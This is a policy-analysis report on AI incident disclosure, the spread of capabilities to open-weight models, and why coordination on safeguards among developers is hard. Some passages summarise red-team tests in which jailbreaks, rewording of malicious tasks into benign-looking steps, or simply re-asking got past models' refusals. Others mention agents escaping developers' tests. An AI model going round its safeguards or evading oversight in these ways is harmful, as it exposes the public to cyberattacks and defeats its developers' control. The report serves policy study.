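Disclosure varied greatly with who bore the harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They had left out the risk type in 42% of fraud and manipulation incidents, a higher share than for system failures, even though one might expect a company to worry about fraud on its own service. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that victims usually bear the loss and that the law largely shields platforms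 from liability for what others post.

To test whether companies that list more risks match more incidents by luck, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%, so luck doesn't explain the neglect of social harms.

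The test was also lenient, since a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counted as disclosure of a later chatbot error even if the company never mentioned that error. Under a still looser test that accepted any disclosed AI harm, 26% of incidents remained unmatched. But the study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The 50% figure therefore describes listed companies that appear in the news rather than the AI industry as a whole.

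The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, which suggests that disclosure is improving. The share fell because incidents of disclosed types rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70, while those of undisclosed types stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter.

### What the record of harm to children leaves out

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers independently coded each incident for the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the failure most directly involved, then settled their disagreements.

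The largest group of harms to individual children concerned dignity and identity, with 475 incidents, including 316 of sexualisation and 131 of sexual exploitation. Psychological harm followed with 409. Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects what becomes public, because news and legal systems favour sudden events that someone can act on. Their coding scheme included desensitisation, but none of the 1,331 incidents received that code. This does not show that AI has desensitised no children, because desensitisation is gradual and seldom produces a story.

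Harm from a single event is easier to notice than harm that develops gradually. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. That event had a time, a place and witnesses. A 14-year-old's relationship with a Character.AI chatbot developed over months before his suicide in 2024. Such an exchange could end in harm even if no single message broke a rule, and the relationship might have remained private if he had not died.

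In the study, failures in how organisations deployed, designed or governed a product accounted for 779 incidents (59%), misuse for 297 (22%), technical failures of the model for 196 (15%) and privacy failures for 59 (4%). The 15% understates what developers could prevent together, because each incident received a single main cause. When pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make nude images of female classmates in 2023, for example, the researchers coded the case as malicious use, although an image tool without restrictions on depicting real minors had also contributed. The coders' agreement on causes was only moderate, and Jiao and colleagues treat those results as provisional.

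### Incidents relative to use

More people use AI every year, so the number of incidents can rise even as each use becomes safer. Road safety experts account for this kind of growth by dividing deaths by miles driven. Trout and colleagues tried something similar for AI, using four kinds of incident data (database records, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic) and five measures of use, such as ChatGPT's weekly users and business spending on models. They set each series to 1 in its first year, where the data allowed, and then averaged the series.

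From 2023 to 2025, their incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and their usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents relative to use fell by about 80%. The researchers repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two data series each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of them. It rose only when they removed both the database records and the lawsuits. That left just the companies' figures, and most of the 2023 data for those was missing.

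A decline in visibility could produce the same pattern. If every filter's pass rate had dropped from 50% to 38%, records per use would have fallen by about 81% with no improvement in safety. That would be a large drop in pass rates, and a partial improvement in safety seems more plausible, but its size is very uncertain. The incident index mixes actual harm, blocked attempts and legal allegations. Some measures of use are also inflated because newer models process far more text to answer the same question.

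The only comparison within a single company gives a much smaller fall. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about an eighth. Greater detection effort could have kept the number of actions high, so this may understate any improvement. The report openly acknowledges these weaknesses, although its lead author works for a company that insures AI and it argues that insurers can cover AI profitably. Even on its favourable figures, total incidents nearly quadrupled, so there were more victims despite the lower rate per message.

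Better estimates would require companies to publish more about how people use their models and what harm follows. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose, suggests that they are publishing less. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with large gaps on the effects of models after release. The average can fall because the index adds secretive companies or its criteria get harder, so the drop doesn't prove that any particular company became less open. But outsiders still lack the figures they need to distinguish how common a harm is from how visible it is.

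### Does visibility bring companies together?

There is a hopeful argument that the problem will partly correct itself, because as AI spreads, its harms will become more visible, the public will blame the whole industry, and companies will act together to protect their shared reputation. This would follow from the theory of Askell and colleagues, in which large shared losses make cooperation more likely.

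Harm has become more visible in some respects. Outsiders exposed the wiki incident, and investors now read about more kinds of AI risk than they did in 2022. But while a dramatic failure by an agent can reach the news in days, frauds and slow psychological harm may spread with little public notice. Pressure from visible harm would therefore push companies to prevent embarrassing events, which may not be the most damaging.

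The evidence that blame spreads from one AI company to others is mixed. After the Hugging Face breach, state lawmakers called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact, but California's lawsuit was against OpenAI, since a lawsuit needs a particular defendant. When one company is clearly at fault, its rivals may even gain customers. When nobody can tell whose model caused a harm, people may well blame "AI", but no particular company has to pay for the harm. Shared blame is most likely to lead to action when a government threatens rules for the whole industry.

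Publicity can change what a company does. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings, and that AI providers narrowed gaps in their systems' accuracy after an independent audit made those gaps public. They also describe how Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in 2023, and how Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. The pressure in those two cases came from regulators, courts or the press, and each company acted alone.

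Joint action appears to be rarer. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract the reported responses from 9,705 database entries and sorted them into 32 types. The types include court action, compensation, restrictions on a product and outright denial, but none covers competitors acting together. This is weak evidence against the hopeful argument, because the researchers used only one article per entry, often the first report, and companies would take longer to reach an agreement. News articles also leave out most of what engineers do privately.

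The Hugging Face breach led to Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, so at least one visible incident prompted companies to organise. But OpenAI, the developer responsible for the breach, did not join, so the claim that visible incidents lead companies to coordinate is at best partly right.

Published counts can also make the companies that look hardest for harm appear to be the worst. Suppose two developers each cause 1,000 harms a year. Company A detects 60% of them and publishes every case, so the public sees 600. Company B detects 10% and publishes half of those, so the public sees 50. Company A looks 12 times as dangerous. If A then halves its actual harm while B changes nothing, A still publishes 300 cases and looks six times as dangerous.

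OpenAI's experience lends this some support, since every batch of cases it publishes brings new headlines about rogue agents. But concealment can also hurt a company. MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, describes how OpenAI had to answer for the wiki incident only after Reuters revealed it, and the silence became part of the story. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that risk. Disclosing risks may therefore protect a company's share price, though the study doesn't show that publishing its own incidents does the same. A company has good reason to disclose an event first if it expects outsiders to discover it, but is much more tempted to keep quiet about an event visible only in its own logs.

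OpenAI acknowledges that no industry-wide standard exists for disclosing such behaviour and hopes to develop one with other developers, researchers and governments. A standard would make comparisons fairer if it required companies to state how much of their traffic they check and let an outsider test how much they miss. In the example, an auditor who established that A publishes 60% of its harms and B publishes 5% could work out that both had caused 1,000. Company A would welcome that calculation and B would have good reason to avoid it, so a voluntary standard is likely to attract the developers whose figures were already the most complete.

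## How capabilities spread to more developers

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first developers that had it to many others. As a capability diffuses, more developers need safeguards that work. Diffusion differs from adoption, which is growth in the number of people who use AI. If a billion people use a chatbot that only one company can build, adoption is high but there has been no diffusion, and that company can still change the chatbot for everyone overnight. Once thirty companies can build an equally good chatbot, a fraudster can try all thirty, even if most of them have few customers.

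### Falling costs

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) attributes the spread of AI capabilities to the falling cost of training. A dollar buys more computation each year, and better algorithms need less computation to reach the same result. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

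As the cost of a given level of performance falls, more developers can reach that level (the access effect). The same budget also buys a better model, so the largest investors move further ahead (the performance effect).

According to the paper, the computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of 2^(1 + 24/9), or about 12.7, every two years. The table applies this to three example developers with constant budgets and shows what each budget is worth at first-year prices.

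| Developer and budget | Start | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor, $100 million | $100 million | $1.3 billion | $16 billion | $205 billion |
| Smaller company, $10 million | $10 million | $127 million | $1.6 billion | $20 billion |
| Research group, $100,000 | $100,000 | $1.3 million | $16 million | $205 million |

Suppose a model that can run a convincing fraud initially costs $100 million to train, which only the large investor can afford. The smaller company can train one within two years and the research group within six, by which time the large investor is training something far more capable. The smaller company reaches the level of capability that fraud requires even though it never closes the tenfold gap in spending.

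The nine-month figure comes from image recognition, and language models may improve at a different rate. Still, the 161-fold fall in cost over four years in the example is close to the 200-fold fall for ImageNet. The assumption of fixed budgets is less realistic, since the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than others. Training also takes skilled staff and data, which do not get cheaper in the same way.

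For hazards short of catastrophe, the access effect matters more. A fraudster needs a message that a bank's customer will believe, and once a model can write one, a more capable model adds little. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling, and give the example of an app that recognises a fixed set of voice commands and gains nothing from a model that understands rarer words. Sexualised images have a similar ceiling, because an image does its harm once it looks real. Progress at the frontier therefore does not make these hazards harder to produce, and the number of developers able to produce them keeps growing.

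Computer break-ins are a partial exception. Defenders also get better tools, so the capability needed for a successful attack can rise, and even a small lead over the other side may matter a lot. Banks can also get better at screening payments, but their customers' ability to spot fraudulent messages does not improve at the same pace.

### Shortcuts

Most developers can gain advanced capabilities before training becomes cheap, because when a company publishes a model's weights, the model's capabilities spread immediately and permanently. The company may have ordinary commercial reasons to publish. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). With the weights public, other firms could run the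 model on their own machines.

Running a downloaded model is also getting easier. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This works on closed models because it requires only ordinary access. The copy learns what the questions cover, so a company that asks only about programming may get the programming skill but few examples of the stronger model refusing requests. The stronger model's developer can stop this only by recognising the pattern of requests, and some developers now look for such patterns together.

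Developers can add a particular skill to an existing model by fine-tuning it. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Someone with another model's weights and enough computing power could attempt the same. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add ordinary software that lets it carry out long tasks.

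Finally, a reseller can open accounts with a closed developer and sell access to people the developer would have turned away. This is closer to adoption than to diffusion, since the model stays on the developer's servers. The difference matters for coordination because developers who share information about suspicious accounts can cut off a reseller, at least until it opens new accounts, but nobody can cut off a downloaded copy.

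### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones measures how long a capability takes to become available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated this lag from an index of general ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

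These figures grow by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer.

In October, Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That put it six to seven months behind. The best closed model scored 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

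The lag estimates of three months and six or seven months differ partly because of when the lag was measured. Epoch AI made its comparison when GLM-5.3 was several weeks old and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not yet exist. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, about four months after GPT-5.5 had passed GLM-5.3's score. The cybersecurity lag would therefore have been about four months if measured at release, as Raschka does.

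The rest of the difference seems to be real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on breaking into simulated computer networks without help. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as the Anthropic model, which dates from June. When its weights appeared, the open model was therefore about five months behind in break-ins, compared with about two months in general ability. Some of the gap between these figures arises because Raschka counts only models open to the public, and Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models.

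Tests that developers can see in advance also make the lag look shorter. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 75% on a public programming test, against 87% for Opus 4.8, and 42% against 61% on a test that CAISI had kept private.

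Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in cybersecurity has narrowed since 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and AISI's December results suggest the lag has stayed about the same since. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

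Price may matter as much as the lag to someone who needs thousands of attempts. One long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than the other two.

These lags are not very informative about fraud, because language models could write a convincing fake bank message years ago and open-weight models have long since passed that level. The lag is a useful warning for computer break-ins, where the newest models can still do things that older ones cannot.

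### Do safeguards spread too?

A developer can reproduce a capability without reproducing the safeguards that came with it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in July 2026. It sent the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose, and then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that contained no malicious wording and involved building a working attack on browser software step by step.

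The contrast suggests that Z.ai trained the model to recognise bad intentions more than dangerous work. On sensitive questions in biology, GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models in the test but less often than the other Chinese ones. It also resisted all 31 publicly known methods of hijacking an agent through the emails and documents it reads.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its hosted service, but tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on. This comparison is harsh on Z.ai's engineers, but it reflects the options of an attacker, who can also download the model. It probably still understates the risk, because CAISI tested only whether clever wording could get past the model's trained refusals, and people who have the weights can remove those refusals altogether.

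The results also show that equally open models can have safeguards of different quality. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. GLM-5.2, which is just as open as DeepSeek's models, did better in 2026. Training a model to refuse still makes casual misuse harder.

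In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple techniques for getting round GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic sells a rival product and knows its own defences well, so the result for its own models deserves more caution than the figures for GLM-5.3. AISI, which has no product to sell, found similar weaknesses in earlier open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers simply asked again.

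Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. According to a news report by Baptista and Chen, its protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse. Only the training stayed with the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. The two companies can keep that requirement for as long as they like.

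### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using agent software that security testers had written for authorised work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the spread of this software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Neither open models nor resold access requires new training, and the NCSC did not say how much each contributed.

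By its account, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical criminal could not already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits the access effect, in which an existing ability reaches more people, but some of the rise may come from criminals who already had the means and only now learned to use them.

Three weeks earlier the NCSC had been more tentative. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number that attackers exploited. Both statements could be true if attackers were using AI to exploit the same flaws as before more often, or if victims' reports took some weeks to arrive.

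According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the count doesn't separate those from the rest or show which models the attackers used. One flaw in a widely used product can also produce hundreds of reports at once.

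GLM-5.3's weights came out just before the rise began, so diffusion is a plausible cause, but the timing does not prove it. Investigators would need to recover the attackers' software and identify which model it called in enough cases to distinguish downloaded models from resold accounts, which call for different responses.

### What diffusion is good for

The spread of capabilities also brings large benefits, and a policy that slowed it would sacrifice some of them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones without a signal. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software and chooses examples that support its position, but a closed service would struggle to meet either need.

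AISI worries about the use of open models in attacks, but it also lists their advantages. A hospital or ministry can run an open model without sending data to the developer, and nobody can withdraw the model or change it without notice. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

Defenders also benefit when capabilities spread. Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software should have advanced tools, which American companies' restricted models do not provide them. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents supports this argument.

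### Using the lag to prepare

If the spread of capabilities is hard to stop and often useful, the delay before it happens is valuable. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that keeping dangerous capabilities in a few hands is the wrong approach to misuse. Because the cost of reproducing a capability keeps falling, she argued, holding it back would take increasingly intrusive control over who may use computers and for what. She would instead use the time before a capability becomes widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build society's defences.

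Heim and Pilz call the same interval a critical period in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. They suggest that leading developers use their better models to find weaknesses before others can exploit them. They are less willing than Toner to give up on restriction, and want governments to be ready to delay the spread of capabilities where attack is inherently easier than defence, as it may be in biology.

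Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before comparable models reached attackers. That is a substantial head start for defenders, though a weakness still has to be fixed after it is found, and the fix has to reach the software's users.

In the autumn, Epoch AI reported a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each attack cost about $1,000. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers until users receive it, and the more flaws defenders fix during that lag, the more opportunities attackers have. The remedy is to deliver fixes faster, which software companies can do whatever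 happens to the models.

Defenders are also slow for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He concludes that the industry should not publish models with dangerous capabilities at all. His point about hospitals is convincing, since a lag of four to seven months is short for an organisation that replaces its computers every few years. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, is more hopeful. Emergency teams were overstretched in October, but he took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people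 and money were going into repairs.

Restricting a single developer delays the spread of capabilities only briefly. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 model for about two weeks, then allowed roughly 100 vetted organisations to use it again. GLM-5.2, which appeared the same month, scored 21% on CAISI's hardest attack-building test, while even the older Mythos Preview scored 57%. SecureWorld's *Alert* therefore goes too far in arguing that GLM-5.2 undercut the reasoning behind the restriction. By the end of August, however, GLM-5.3 had come within five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

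Toner's approach works best for computer break-ins, where defenders can fix the vulnerable software. Fraud and image abuse have no equivalent fix, and the models needed for them are already widely available, so no buffer remains. Banks can still delay suspicious payments and social networks can remove abusive images faster, but they have to do so while the harm is happening.

Defenders can use the lag to prepare for a newer capability only once they know it exists. The largest investors will usually know first, and Pilz and colleagues want governments to arrange for these investors to share what they find. If other developers need six months to catch up and the first developer says nothing for two months, defenders have four months to prepare.

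## Why more developers make coordination harder

Defenders can use the lag before a capability spreads only if the developers who already have it cooperate, and cooperation may get harder as more developers catch up. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. How well people are protected from AI misuse depends on what every capable developer does, including developers whose products they never use.
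2. Each additional developer adds another chance that somebody's safeguards are weak.
3. Reaching an agreement, and checking that everyone keeps it, costs more in a larger group.
4. A developer pays the full cost of its own safeguards but shares the gains with its rivals and the public.
5. Therefore, unless something offsets these effects, protection falls as the number of capable developers grows.

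The premises come from economists and philosophers who mostly had other problems in mind, and AI developers fit their assumptions only in part.

### Where the premises come from

The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), imagined a round island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the dike along its stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone. AI developers face the same weakest-link problem when the least careful developer determines how well everyone is protected. Hirshleifer contrasted the island with cases where contributions add up and cases where only the best contribution counts. Finding software flaws is often the last type, because one developer that finds and reports a flaw can protect everyone who uses the software.

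Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about the island because a citizen who skimps on a dike floods his own land too, so he has good reason to build it as high as his neighbours' dikes. AI developers can also depend on the least careful among them, but they have much less reason to match one another's precautions, since fraud victims are seldom their customers.

Even careful developers can end up with weak safeguards. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take some step alone. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the step would do good. If the step is harmful, it still happens when just one person is too optimistic, which is more likely in a larger group. The argument assumes that people's errors are at least partly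 independent and that the others cannot undo the step. Publishing a model's weights fits both assumptions well, but releasing a hosted chatbot fits less well because its developer can tighten a filter the next day.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the main source for the premises about costs. Suppose a safeguard costs one developer $10 million and raises the whole industry's profits by $40 million by increasing trust in AI. With three equal developers, each gains about $13 million, so any of them would pay the full cost. With five, each gains $8 million, so none would. With fifty, each gains only $0.8 million. The safeguard's cost and total benefit are the same in all three cases, but the payer's share of the benefit shrinks as the number of developers grows. Olson assumed that group members pursue their own interests and that nobody rewards those who contribute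 or punishes those who don't.

Olson also argued that larger groups are harder to organise. If every pair of developers had to make a separate agreement, five developers would need 10 agreements, 20 would need 190 and 50 would need 1,225. A central body would reduce the 1,225 agreements to 50, one with each developer. But someone would still have to test 50 sets of safeguards, and some developers will be in countries where the body has no influence.

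Competition increases what a developer stands to lose by being careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can give up safety for speed, the fastest team wins, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This is a reason for developers to share warnings about attacks rather than news of their progress.

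In the race model, the winner takes everything, but several companies can sell chatbots or image generators profitably. The pressure to cut corners is therefore weaker for hazards short of catastrophe.

### Two calculations

How much the number of developers matters depends on whether one failure is enough to cause the harm. Suppose one failure is enough, and each of n developers independently has a 0.95 probability of keeping adequate safeguards. The probability that all of them do so is 0.95ⁿ.

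| Developers | Chance that all have adequate safeguards | Chance that at least one does not | Reliability each would need for a 95% chance that all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 99.0% |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 99.7% |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 99.9% |

Complete protection goes from likely to very unlikely in the example, even though no developer gets worse. To keep its probability at 0.77 as the number of developers grows from 5 to 50, each developer would have to cut its own chance of failure from 5% to about 0.5%.

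The calculation treats a lapse at a company with a thousand users as equal to one at a company with a hundred million. For many hazards that is wrong, because the harm adds up across everyone's use. If harm is proportional to use, and careful firms with 90% of the use block 80% of the harm on their services, they cut total harm by 72% (0.9 × 0.8), even if every other developer does nothing.

Some of the people blocked by developers with stronger safeguards will turn to a developer with weaker ones, which is called displacement. The table starts from 100 units of harm. If half of the blocked misuse moves and succeeds, the reduction in harm falls to 36%.

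| Share of blocked misuse displaced | Harm left at careful firms | Harm at other firms | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 72% |
| A quarter | 18 | 28 | 54% |
| Half | 18 | 46 | 36% |
| All | 18 | 82 | 0% |

At 50% displacement, the careful firms still prevent more than a third of the harm, but harm at the other firms rises from 10 units to 46. A regulator that looked at only one group would either overestimate the overall reduction in harm or miss it.

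The two calculations lead to different policies. If one failure is enough to cause the harm, coordination among the largest firms achieves little, because recruiting the last developer matters as much as recruiting the first. The largest firms can achieve a great deal on their own when harm accumulates across incidents. The main uncertainty in that case is how many of the people they block will keep trying.

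### Which hazards fit which model

The placements below are judgements about how each hazard works. None of them rests on a measured rate of displacement.

| Hazard | Closest model | Does blocked misuse move? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes weights that make a new kind of attack possible | Weakest link | It has no need to, because anyone can download the model |
| A skilled attacker wants to break into one particular company | Weakest link | Yes, to any model that is capable enough |
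| Criminals send fraudulent messages in bulk | Adds up | Often, because fraud is their business |
| People make sexualised images of others | Adds up | Determined users move, and casual ones may give up |
| A chatbot encourages a vulnerable user to self-harm | Adds up | Rarely, because the user did not come looking for harm |
| An agent escapes from its developer's tests | Adds up | No, because nobody is trying to misuse it |

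A safeguard against image abuse may do nothing for a particular victim even if it greatly reduces the total number of victims. A woman whose former partner is determined to humiliate her faces a weakest-link problem, since he needs only one model that will produce the images. A regulator who wants fewer victims overall can make real progress by stopping the many people who would make such images only if it took ten seconds, because each person stopped lowers the total.

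The argument that more developers make coordination harder is weakest for chatbot harm to vulnerable users and for runaway agents. A developer that makes its chatbot safer for suicidal users protects them whatever its rivals do, and few of those users will look for a more dangerous chatbot. More developers still means more companies that have to take precautions, but one company's failure to do so doesn't undo the protection another provides.

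### Permission to match a weaker rival

If all the misuse a developer blocked moved to a rival's model, the developer's safeguards would cost money without preventing any misuse. Some companies have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research centre GovAI, found that 13 organisations had published frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already make possible.

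Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, and it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set stricter conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the rival's position, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

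Meta's framework treated a model as critical only if a given attack would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, that test would count neither of two equally dangerous models as critical, because an attacker who lost access to one could use the other.

These clauses deal with catastrophic risks, and the brief gives no example of a company using one. They matter for lesser hazards because companies are more tempted to apply the same reasoning there. A company that hesitates to weaken its protection against biological weapons may be less reluctant to weaken an image filter when several rivals have none.

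Williams and colleagues argue that a company can relax its safeguards against misuse without adding to the total risk only if attackers know about a rival model with weaker safeguards, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. According to the brief, the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths that an attacker can combine. Attackers may also stay with the product they know. The argument for relaxing safeguards does not apply to accidents such as bad health advice, since a second unsafe chatbot exposes a second group of users.

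A company would also have to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its hidden safeguards are. Companies struggle to judge this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to overrate a rival's model and underrate the safeguards on it.

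Small relaxations can also accumulate even if every company judges its own correctly. Suppose ten developers in turn each accept a 5% increase in total risk as too small to matter, each measuring from the level the previous one left. The risk ends up 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), although no developer accepted an increase of more than 5%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and contrast it with a sudden collapse in which one defector leads everyone else to follow. OpenAI's promise to stay above the weakest rival would slow either process but might not stop it, because a third company could take OpenAI's lowered level as its own baseline.

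Companies could avoid the accumulation by measuring every change from a fixed date. After the tenth relaxation, the comparison would show the full 63%. But someone would have to track the total across the industry, and no single company has a reason to do that.

The law may discourage some of this. The brief compares developers to the owners of asbestos mines that employed the same worker one after another. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold them all liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could apply when several models contribute to intimate images of the same person. A company that recognised a danger and then weakened its protections against it would find it especially hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

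### Not knowing what the others will do

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that uncertainty, as well as cost, makes coordination harder. He draws on experiments in which players contribute to a common fund that prevents a disaster if it reaches a certain level. When the players know the level, each can see that the group will fail without their share. When they don't know it, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Mengesha thinks this happens because each player becomes less confident that the others will contribute, and so sees less point in contributing. He thinks AI developers are in the same position, because they disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how their rivals would respond to it.

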